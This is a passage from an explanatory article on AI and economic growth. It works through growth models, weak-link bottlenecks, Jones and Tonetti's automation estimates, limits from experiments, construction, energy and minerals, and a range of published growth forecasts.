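| People do production, and research input grows by 45% a year | Steady at 25% | As long as research input keeps growing that fast |
| Machines do all production, with fixed technology and prices | Steady at s × B − δ | Until land, energy or materials run short |
| The same, but the cost of an AI worker halves every 2.5 years | Rises | About 1.7 years |
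| The same, but the cost falls 13-fold a year | Rises | About ten weeks |
| Machines do all production, but doubling them raises output by only 87% | Falls | About 13 years |
| Automation stops at 30% of tasks | Rises, then falls back | A few years at most |

If machines also do all the research, growth keeps rising, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

Steady growth of 25 percent a year with machines doing all the work requires the odd combination of AI that can do every job and no further improvement in technology or the price of AI. Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, holds technology fixed to keep the estimates cautious, not because progress is expected to stop. Scarce land or materials could offset the improvements and keep growth near 25 percent for longer, but nothing in these models makes the scarcity and the improvements cancel out.

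Growth is also very sensitive to saving when capital wears out quickly. If AI workers cost $15,000 each and capital depreciates by an average of 25 percent a year, people need to save a third of output for the economy to grow by 25 percent a year. If they saved a fifth instead, growth would fall to about 5 percent.

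## Tasks that stay slow and hold back the rest

One slow task can limit production however much people invest in everything else. Economists call such a task a weak link. A phone company, for example, has to design, make, advertise and sell its phones, and help its customers. If AI did all the design work instantly and at no cost, the phones might improve, but the company could still sell only as many as its factories made.

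The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. It made no difference how well the other parts worked. Michael Kremer, the economist who modelled ancient population growth, published an "O-ring theory" of economic development in 1993.

Across the economy, too, computing power has grown far more than productivity. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

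Weak links matter for the most dramatic results in growth theory. Davidson and colleagues' threshold for explosive growth, automating about 13 percent of all work, assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Tasks act as weak links only when the elasticity is below one, so the threshold does not account for them.

### What unlimited output is worth

Sort all tasks into those that AI takes over, with output X, and the rest, with output N. The standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is

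Y^(−r) = a × X^(−r) + b × N^(−r), where r = (1 − σ) / σ

The weights a and b show how important each group is. If σ is below one, r is positive, so X^(−r) shrinks towards zero as X grows. Total output Y rises, but only to a ceiling that depends on N.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out that ceiling from a number that statisticians can observe. In competitive markets, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals s, the share of national income that the X tasks earn. If AI becomes infinitely productive at those tasks, the first term vanishes and a fraction 1 − s of the original total remains. Solving for Y gives

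new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the economy in the formula behaves like a computer program whose steps run one after another. If one step takes 2 percent of the running time, even eliminating it lets the computer run the program only about 2 percent more often. Software earns about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer.

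The table shows the gain for software and for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, which is half of labour's share. The last column is a further calculation that assumes displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there.

| Elasticity between tasks | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | The same, if displaced workers move |
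|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, for which their formula gives a gain of 19 percent for cognitive work (they print 18). An economy growing at 25 percent a year would add 19 percent to its output in about nine months.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a similar calculation from an article by Charles Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour also raises GDP by 19 percent. Cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs in Jones's calculation, rather than a third, and with that share the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2.

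The gain also depends on what the displaced workers do. If half the workforce no longer had to do office work and could nurse, teach or build instead, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would rise from 19 to 48 percent. The 48 percent figure is probably too high, since workers may be less productive in a new occupation, as when an accountant becomes an electrician. Both figures leave out further automation and faster research, so they describe the effect of a single change and are not forecasts.

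### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed that literature in 2022 and estimated an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young about 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025.

These studies measure something slightly different from σ. When wages rise, a company can buy more machines for tasks that machines already do, or use machines for tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, while σ holds the division of tasks fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits. The range still matters, because unlimited cognitive work adds 19 percent to output with an elasticity of 0.3 and about 158 percent with 0.7.

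The share of business income going to computers is a more direct clue. If computers could easily replace other inputs, this share would have grown as they became cheaper. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere. We would expect this fall if the elasticity of substitution is below one, because the quantity of computers then rises too little to offset the drop in price. But most of those computers could not act on their own, so the evidence may apply less to machines that can do a whole job.

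All the estimates also come from economies in which the mix of inputs changed gradually, but the formula applies them to a case where one input becomes infinite. In that case, the true elasticity could be higher or lower than the estimates.

### How much machines have already taken over

Automating a fixed set of tasks yields a limited gain, but the set of automated tasks has grown throughout modern history. To measure how quickly, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of the economy's tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical agency records this, so they used Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that looks up and compiles sources, to search the literature.

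For each industry, the chatbot listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do by hand, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. Across American private business, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

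When machines take over a task, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation at 1.7 percent a year raises output per worker by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year, provided machines keep up on the tasks they do. This is enough to account for nearly all the growth the researchers had to explain, leaving almost nothing for people getting better at the tasks themselves. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because, without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

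Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies had kept adopting better machines, but only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Past growth came mainly from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

These conclusions depend heavily on the chatbot's answers. If the true rate of automation were half its estimate, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check that the answers are consistent, but consistent answers could still be wrong, for example about how a factory worked in 1957.

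### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and machines take over more tasks in production and research. Returns to research are one third, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply.

In one simulation where machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent to people forever.

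The same simulation has a startling long-run growth rate of 19 percent a year, in the case where the human share of tasks dwindles towards zero without ever reaching it. This figure is fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ (capital phi) measures the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 and assume that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. With Φ at 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent. With Φ at 1 or above, it would explode. And if population stopped growing while Φ stayed at 0.95, long-run growth would be zero.

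In the other simulation, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030, approaches 10 percent in 2040 and, unless some essential tasks always need people, becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In a simplified version of the model, growth would rise from 20 to 30 percent in about a year and a half. The simulated economy starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

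Jones and Tonetti are still revising their estimates. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which machines improved five points a year faster than people and full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. Charles Jones's May slides show faster growth than the March paper does. In the fastest case, which he now calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes the model, says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs as well.

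### How fast automation has to go

An economy can escape its weak links if machines take them over quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti express the required speed through Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

In the historical case, output grows by 3 percent a year. Some of that growth funds research, which leads to machines that take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year (the automation rate). This raises output per worker by 2.4 percent a year, and people getting better at their work adds another 0.5 percentage points. The resulting growth is 2.9 percent, slightly less than the initial 3 percent, so this feedback by itself would slowly fade. If the result were above 3 percent, growth would speed up with each round.

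With an elasticity of 0.3, the boundary between a feedback that fades and one that explodes is an automation rate of 1.75 percent a year. The historical estimate of the automation rate is 1.7 percent, and the gap between the two is far smaller than the likely error in the chatbot's estimates. With the other numbers unchanged, the boundary is 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.2 and 1.25 percent if it is 0.5.

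Crossing the boundary does not bring fast growth soon. In the computer-industry case, machines take over 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year and Φ is about 2, yet the explosion takes nearly 40 years.

By the same reasoning, growth of 25 percent a year, or 24 percent per worker, would require machines to take over about 16 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate. At that rate, the share of tasks that people do would halve about every four years. These figures assume an elasticity of 0.3 and stable shares of income for capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, the required rate falls to about 12 percent a year.

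Growth of 20 to 30 percent a year has to stop if some tasks always need people. People did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at all but the last 3 percent, and the whole workforce moves to those. Output per worker would eventually be about 18 times as large as in 2023, which equals 13 years of growth at 25 percent a year. Afterwards, income could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

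If some tasks always require people, the economy could still grow very fast for a decade, but not for several decades unless that set of tasks is tiny. Jones and Tonetti suggest several possible tasks of this kind, including running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

### The last human steps in research

Slow tasks also hold back research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could progress if AI did some of its work. He usually sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.5. People account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest.

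The speed-up is larger than in the earlier formula because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. If machines become infinitely productive at a set of tasks, research speeds up by a factor of

(1 / human share of the original spending)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where the human share covers only the tasks that people still do. The table applies this to several levels of automation. The last two columns convert the speed-up into income, using American returns to research of 0.32 and the same assumptions as the earlier calculations of research input.

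| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed of research | Eventual output per worker | Equivalent years of 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but existing machines become infinitely good | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 2 |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.1 times | 3 |
| 50% | 9 times | 3.2 times | 5 |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times | 13 |

Raising the share of human tasks that AI does from half to nine tenths makes research 25 times as fast. Making AI better at the first half would add no speed, because the table already assumes infinite ability at those tasks. On these assumptions, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei has imagined could not speed up research tenfold if people still had to do more than about half of the steps they do now.

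AI doesn't have to be superhuman once it does most of the work. If people keep 40 percent of their present tasks, speeding up research tenfold requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's. If people keep only 20 percent, machines ten times as productive are enough. Automation achieves much less without productivity gains. In Jones's example, research becomes only 2.25 times as fast if machines take over every human task but are no better value than today's research machines.

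The table optimistically assumes infinite productivity for telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as for AI. If AI does only half of the work that machines now do, and people keep all their own tasks, even infinite intelligence speeds up research by just 44 percent. AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, which need little apart from thinking. Drug development depends much more on experiments.

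The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 in research is indirect, but it is better than the evidence for the economy as a whole. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how the output of research teams depends on their members in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The elasticity was below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. These estimates describe how a weak colleague holds back a strong one. A slow experiment may hold back a fast AI in much the same way, but the study did not test that.

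Jones also notes that weak links occur at two levels. Even if AI made research on solar cells ten times as fast, total productivity might rise little while progress in construction or health care stayed slow. Speeding up the whole economy tenfold would require faster research in most fields.

To keep output growing at 25 percent a year, effective research input has to rise by about 49 percent a year. With a constant research budget, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and unlimited AI on the automated tasks, the share of research tasks left to people would have to fall by about 18 percent a year. Growing output can fund a larger research budget, which would lower that figure.

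### Whether the old limits apply to AI

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects its dates. If general-purpose robots can do any job that a person can, no human weak link remains, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Bottlenecks would still exist, but they would come from constraints such as energy instead of human labour.

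In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines do everything, because output is then proportional to capital and machines keep getting better. The dispute is about when that happens. Bayesian Investor bases the early date on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and the claim that physical tasks will follow the same path. That claim is so far an extrapolation, and a bold one for work such as rewiring an old building.

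Charles Jones gives examples of last steps that took far longer than people expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, because the job involves much more than reading scans. In 2005 self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, but two decades later they were still spreading slowly. In both cases AI could do the central task well long before it could do the whole job. But both began with systems built for a single purpose, and a general system might learn the remaining steps much faster.

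Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that the model contains very little specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers, which people could add by investing in chips instead of waiting for the human workforce to grow.

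The point about directed research is good, but it also applies to the past. Companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and with those incentives they achieved the historical rate of about 2 percent a year. To break the pattern, AI has to make the tasks that have been hard to automate easier to automate, as well as more profitable to automate.

Coey also doubts the assumption that each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines. Many people use AI as a tool, and if it makes a nurse or an electrician twice as productive, it strengthens a weak link without replacing the person. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines never make people better at the tasks they keep, which probably makes the simulated growth too slow.

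The elasticity may rise as people reorganise production. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day, but recording lets millions of people hear one performance. Jones and Tonetti allow for new methods of doing an old task, such as ploughing with a tractor instead of an ox, but their list of tasks is fixed. An economy that can drop a slow task, or design products that do not need it, has a higher elasticity in the long run. Nobody knows how much higher, and some redesigns add new tasks that only people can do.

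Evidence from one company suggests that automation can go much faster than the historical rate. Anthropic estimates that lightly supervised AI went from doing 1 percent of its research and development in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, so the share left to people fell by about a quarter in five months. In the model's fastest case, machines take over 4 percent of human tasks in a year. But by Benjamin Jones's formula, Anthropic's level of automation would make research only about four times as fast, even if the AI were infinitely capable. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is roughly half that.

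## Experiments, construction, energy and adoption

An AI that could do every human task would remove the bottlenecks caused by human labor, but it would still have to wait for crops to ripen and concrete to harden. Obstacles outside cognitive work affect growth in different ways. A ten-year ban on AI in medicine would delay an acceleration there but not slow it once it began. If robot factories took five years to build, the economy could still speed up, but the construction time would limit how fast it could grow. A shortage of land or energy would end fast growth some years after it started.

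### Experiments

Experiments barely slow AI down in mathematics and software, because a computer can verify a formal proof in minutes or hours and run many software tests in seconds. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (September 2026), cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI's capabilities are already exploding.

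A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients, and clinical trials account for about half of that. AI could cut the search for a promising molecule from years to months. Choosing better molecules might help even more, since about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. But a trial of an Alzheimer's drug typically follows patients for 18 months, because the disease progresses slowly. Eli Dourado, in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, also cites a rise in trial costs from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient and blames most of it on industry dysfunction.

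Covid vaccines show how much faster medicines can be developed. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Companies overlapped the stages of testing and built up production before they had the results. The trials were also quick because the virus was spreading so fast that, within months, enough volunteers had caught it to show whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug against ageing would not have that advantage.

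Dario Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and even that optimistic forecast allows for delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments among the things that a well-behaved AI could not simply override. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid such bottlenecks. That is a fair doubt about any one bottleneck, but even if most could be avoided, the rest would still delay progress.

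Materials can take even longer to test than drugs. Steel for a power station may have to withstand heat and pressure for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years. Engineers commonly extrapolate to about three times the length of their longest test, so they still need nearly four years of testing. AI could run thousands of tests at once and build better simulations, but it would need some long tests to check the simulations.

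Plant breeders often take around ten years to develop a new wheat variety. By growing plants under lamps for 22 hours a day, they can produce up to six generations a year instead of one or two. Field trials still take several seasons, though a company with land in both hemispheres can fit two seasons into a year.

Slow experiments in medicine, farming and metallurgy probably wouldn't prevent a boom elsewhere. Farming makes up about 4 percent of world output and medicines less than 2 percent, and the industrial expansion Binder describes needs no new drugs, crops or alloys. The delays would matter more later, if people already had plenty of manufactured goods and mainly wanted better health.

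### Construction

| Project | Recent time | Faster example |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | 3.5 years (TSMC's first in Arizona) | About 2 years (Taiwan) |
| Nuclear reactor | About 10 years (Vogtle, Georgia) | 3 years and 3 months (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) |
| Grid connection for an American power plant, from application to operation | Nearly 5 years (2023) | Under 2 years (2008) |
| Large data centre | About 2 years | 4 months (xAI in Memphis, in an existing building) |

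Permits, queues and inexperienced crews explain much of the difference between the columns, so construction could be faster even without robots. American shipyards took 244 days to build the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War, but by 1943 they averaged about six weeks per ship. Some processes would remain slow, however. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps in sequence.

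Erdil and Besiroglu work out how such delays affect an economy in which machines do all the work. They treat the capital that comes into use each year as a moving average of past investment. If the average delay is D years, the growth rate g satisfies

g × (1 + g × D) = growth rate without delays

| Average delay | Growth, if 30% without delays | Growth, if 50% without delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 37% |
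| 3 years | 19% | 27% |
| 5 years | 16% | 23% |
| 10 years | 13% | 18% |

A three-year construction delay cuts 30 percent growth to 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu understate this effect when they say that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. But even a ten-year delay leaves growth several times as fast as today's, so building times limit an acceleration without preventing it.

According to the introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, Binder's fast growth rates hold even under heavy regulation, and cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. A simple calculation supports the claim about infrastructure. If investors can earn 25 percent a year elsewhere, a building's output after its tenth year accounts for only about a tenth of its present value. A shed that goes up in two months and lasts ten years could then be a better investment than a solid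 factory that takes two years to build.

The boom would also start late. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, while millions of humanoid robots would take years to build even with a perfected design. According to the same paper, robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms. Until there are enough robots, AI could raise output by directing human workers.

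### Energy

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would increase a thousandfold in 26 years at 30 percent growth and in 38 years at 20 percent. In recent decades, energy use has grown a little over half as fast as output, because people have used energy more efficiently and bought more services. The last two columns of the table assume it grows exactly half as fast.

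| Growth of output | 100 times the energy, in step with output | 1,000 times, in step | 100 times, at half the rate | 1,000 times, at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 years | 38 years | 51 years | 76 years |
| 25% | 21 years | 31 years | 41 years | 62 years |
| 30% | 18 years | 26 years | 35 years | 53 years |

The half-speed columns may be too optimistic for the early years. Construction and machinery use more energy than most services, and in Binder's calculation they make up a much larger share of the economy.

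About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere, some 8,700 times what people use. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there is room for a thousandfold increase in energy use, but they understate the sunlight by a factor of four and overstate current energy use by a factor of two, so the theoretical limit is higher than they estimate.

The practical limit is much lower. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient, covering all the land on Earth, would produce about 270 times the present energy supply. Covering a tenth of the land would produce 27 times the present supply, enough for 15 years of growth at 25 percent a year if energy use grew as fast as output.

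Nuclear power or solar panels in space could provide more, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 100 times present use, the heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Panels on the ground largely avoid the problem, since they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Moving heavy industry into space would also avoid it, but nobody has built an industrial-scale factory there.

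The speed of building power supplies could limit growth long before energy runs short. World solar generation has recently doubled about every three years, or grown 26 percent a year, but it supplied only 7 percent of electricity in 2024. At that pace, it would take more than 11 years to match all the electricity the world generated in 2024. The energy needed to make panels would allow faster growth. A panel produces that much energy in roughly a year, so a stock of panels growing by 25 percent a year would use about a quarter of its output to make new ones.

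### Land and minerals

Conversable Economist observes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Suppose these fixed inputs earn 10 percent of income, machines do everything else, and the stock of machines grows by 25 percent a year. Output then grows by only 22.5 percent, and better technology has to add the other 2.5 points to reach 25 percent. That is much less than the 14 percent TFP growth needed when people do the production. But if machines are a poor substitute for land, landowners' share of income rises as land gets scarcer. At a share of 40 percent, technology would have to add 10 points a year.

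Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold, which Epoch AI rounds to 100-fold. If built-up land grew by 25 percent a year, in step with the economy, it would cover all habitable land in 19 years. People can reduce the need for this land by building upwards and putting factories in deserts. But almost half of the habitable land is farmland, so building on all of it would first require a different way of growing food.

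Minerals could run short sooner. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and known reserves are close to a billion tonnes. If production grew by 25 percent a year, those reserves would run out in under 11 years. Even all the copper that geologists think is in the ground, about 5.6 billion tonnes, would last only 18 years. A new mine typically takes around 16 years to go from discovery to production, so mining could not expand at that rate without much faster permits and construction.

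Reserves are not a fixed limit, however, because they count only what is profitable to mine today. Higher prices encourage mining of poorer ores, more recycling and the use of substitutes such as aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Binder doubles the capital that mining and energy require to account for harder extraction, and this slows growth only modestly. Most uses of copper have an alternative at some price, though an economy that never found substitutes would run short of it within two decades.

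An unforeseen bottleneck could also stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the beginning of agriculture and that one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. From this they derive a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. A single past case is very little evidence, and they settle on a lower figure after finding plenty of room for land and energy use to expand.

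### Adoption and law

New technologies take time to spread. According to The Dispatch, factories began to use electricity in the 1890s, but it did not overtake steam power until around 1920. To get the full benefit, owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. Companies may have to reorganise just as thoroughly around AI, although they can get it through computers they already own. Binder adds that AI usually costs far less than people for tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, and that its price falls quickly. New companies can therefore undercut old ones that are slow to change.

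If world output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Growth would average 26 percent a year if the same rise took 40 years, and 36 percent if it took 30. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition.

They also expect growth to be fastest near the end, when AI removes the last weak links. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks every year and does them in practically unlimited quantities, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output then grows by 2 percent in the first year, 23 percent in the year the human share of tasks falls from 10 to 9 percent, and 56 percent in the year it falls from 5 to 4 percent. Slow adoption would therefore delay explosive growth, by about 90 years in this example, but not rule it out.

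Laws can also slow growth. Dourado argues that computers and the internet did little for growth because they didn't address the biggest bottlenecks in large industries, including land-use rules and obstacles to energy and transport projects. AI could draft a permit application in minutes, but a planning board might still take two years to approve it.

Governments could also restrict AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright rules that keep data out of training. The largest runs need so much hardware that governments could probably enforce limits for some time, but better algorithms would gradually let people train equally capable AI with fewer chips.

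They doubt that restrictions would last, given how much money and military power a country could gain by lifting them. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. But England was trying to keep a useful technology to itself, while a country that fears AI would restrict it at home. Many countries have restricted nuclear power this way, and those restrictions have lasted for decades.

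If only a few permissive countries grew rapidly, world growth would rise gradually. Suppose countries with a fifth of world output grew by 25 percent a year while the rest stayed at 3 percent. World output would at first grow by about 7 percent a year, and its growth rate would take 13 or 14 years to reach 20 percent. By then the permissive countries would produce more than three quarters of world output, so the others would have come under great pressure to follow.

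### Demand

If AI takes over most work and wages collapse, someone still has to buy what AI produces. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. If the workers lose their wages to machines, all the fish can be sold only if the 10 owners want them. Companies that expect weak sales might stop investing, and output could shrink.

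The owners could buy more machines instead, and new machines count towards GDP just as consumer goods do. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that if owners spent everything on capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. It also says that governments and central banks can make up a temporary shortfall in demand. They could do this by giving people money to spend, so weak demand seems more likely to cause deep slumps than to limit growth permanently.

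People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Fans still pay to watch human chess players, even though ordinary software can beat them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if humans had to keep doing a quarter of tasks for this reason, and the elasticity of substitution were one third, AI could still raise output eightfold, equal to about nine years of growth at 25 percent a year. They think 5 to 10 percent of tasks is more realistic, which would let growth continue for longer. However, they have no direct measurement of what people will want once machines can do everything.

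### Five assumptions and nine objections

Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth. They argue that five assumptions must all hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, rather than on messy jobs, personal services or scarce physical goods.
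- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

They call growth above 10 percent in that period "extremely unlikely" and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033.

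If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But the assumptions are stricter than necessary. For example, even Binder's lowest growth rate, 26 percent, does not depend on explosive progress in research. A cyberattack would have to destroy about 12 percent of output to cut a year's growth from 25 to 10 percent, and attacks that large would have to recur every year to keep growth down.

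Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. This check is useful for forecasts of steady growth, but less so for forecasts of a late burst. An economy that grew 3 percent a year for ten years and 25 percent a year for the next five would end up only about four times as large.

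Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to block growth above 30 percent a year, assuming AI can replace human workers. The table's last column sorts the objections by their likely effect.

| Objection | Chance of blocking explosive growth | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Delays growth |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Delays growth |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Capital caps the speed; land and energy end fast growth |
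| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | Ends fast growth early, until someone fixes it |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Hides growth |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Caps the speed |
| People prefer human work | 1–10% | Ends fast growth |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | Ends fast growth |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None directly; a reason for doubt |

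Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if such AI arrives. Their ratings of the individual objections suggest a lower probability. Taking the middle of each range and treating the objections as independent gives a 24 percent chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. The two argue that the objections share causes, so very capable AI that is good at getting around one bottleneck is probably good at getting around others. This reasoning is sound, but by the same logic, AI that turned out less useful than expected would strengthen several objections at once.

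The two pairs of economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Moll and Imas consider the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider the rest of the century. A 20-year delay from regulation, construction and slow adoption would be compatible with both views.

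## Scenarios and forecasts for the coming decades

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published between March 2023 and September 2025. Some come from academic economists and others from institutions such as Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD.

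Many of the low forecasts multiply the share of tasks AI would affect by the cost savings on those tasks. Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could help with 20 percent of tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent. Labour makes up a little under 60 percent of all costs, so total costs would fall by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Researchers at the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, used similar inputs and also found small effects. But when Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula, they got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's annual figure.

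Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek added an assumed percentage point a year for faster innovation, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered a much larger change, in which AI can do every task within 20 years.

Two large projects followed in 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues) surveyed economists and other forecasters. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues) modelled three possible paths for the American economy. In the table, a plus sign marks growth that AI adds, in percentage points, and entries without one are total growth rates.

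| Source | Date | Horizon | Growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 10 years | +0.07 (TFP) | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | To 2035 | +0.15 | AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies |
| IMF | April 2025 | 5 years, Europe | +0.2 | Acemoglu's method with European data |
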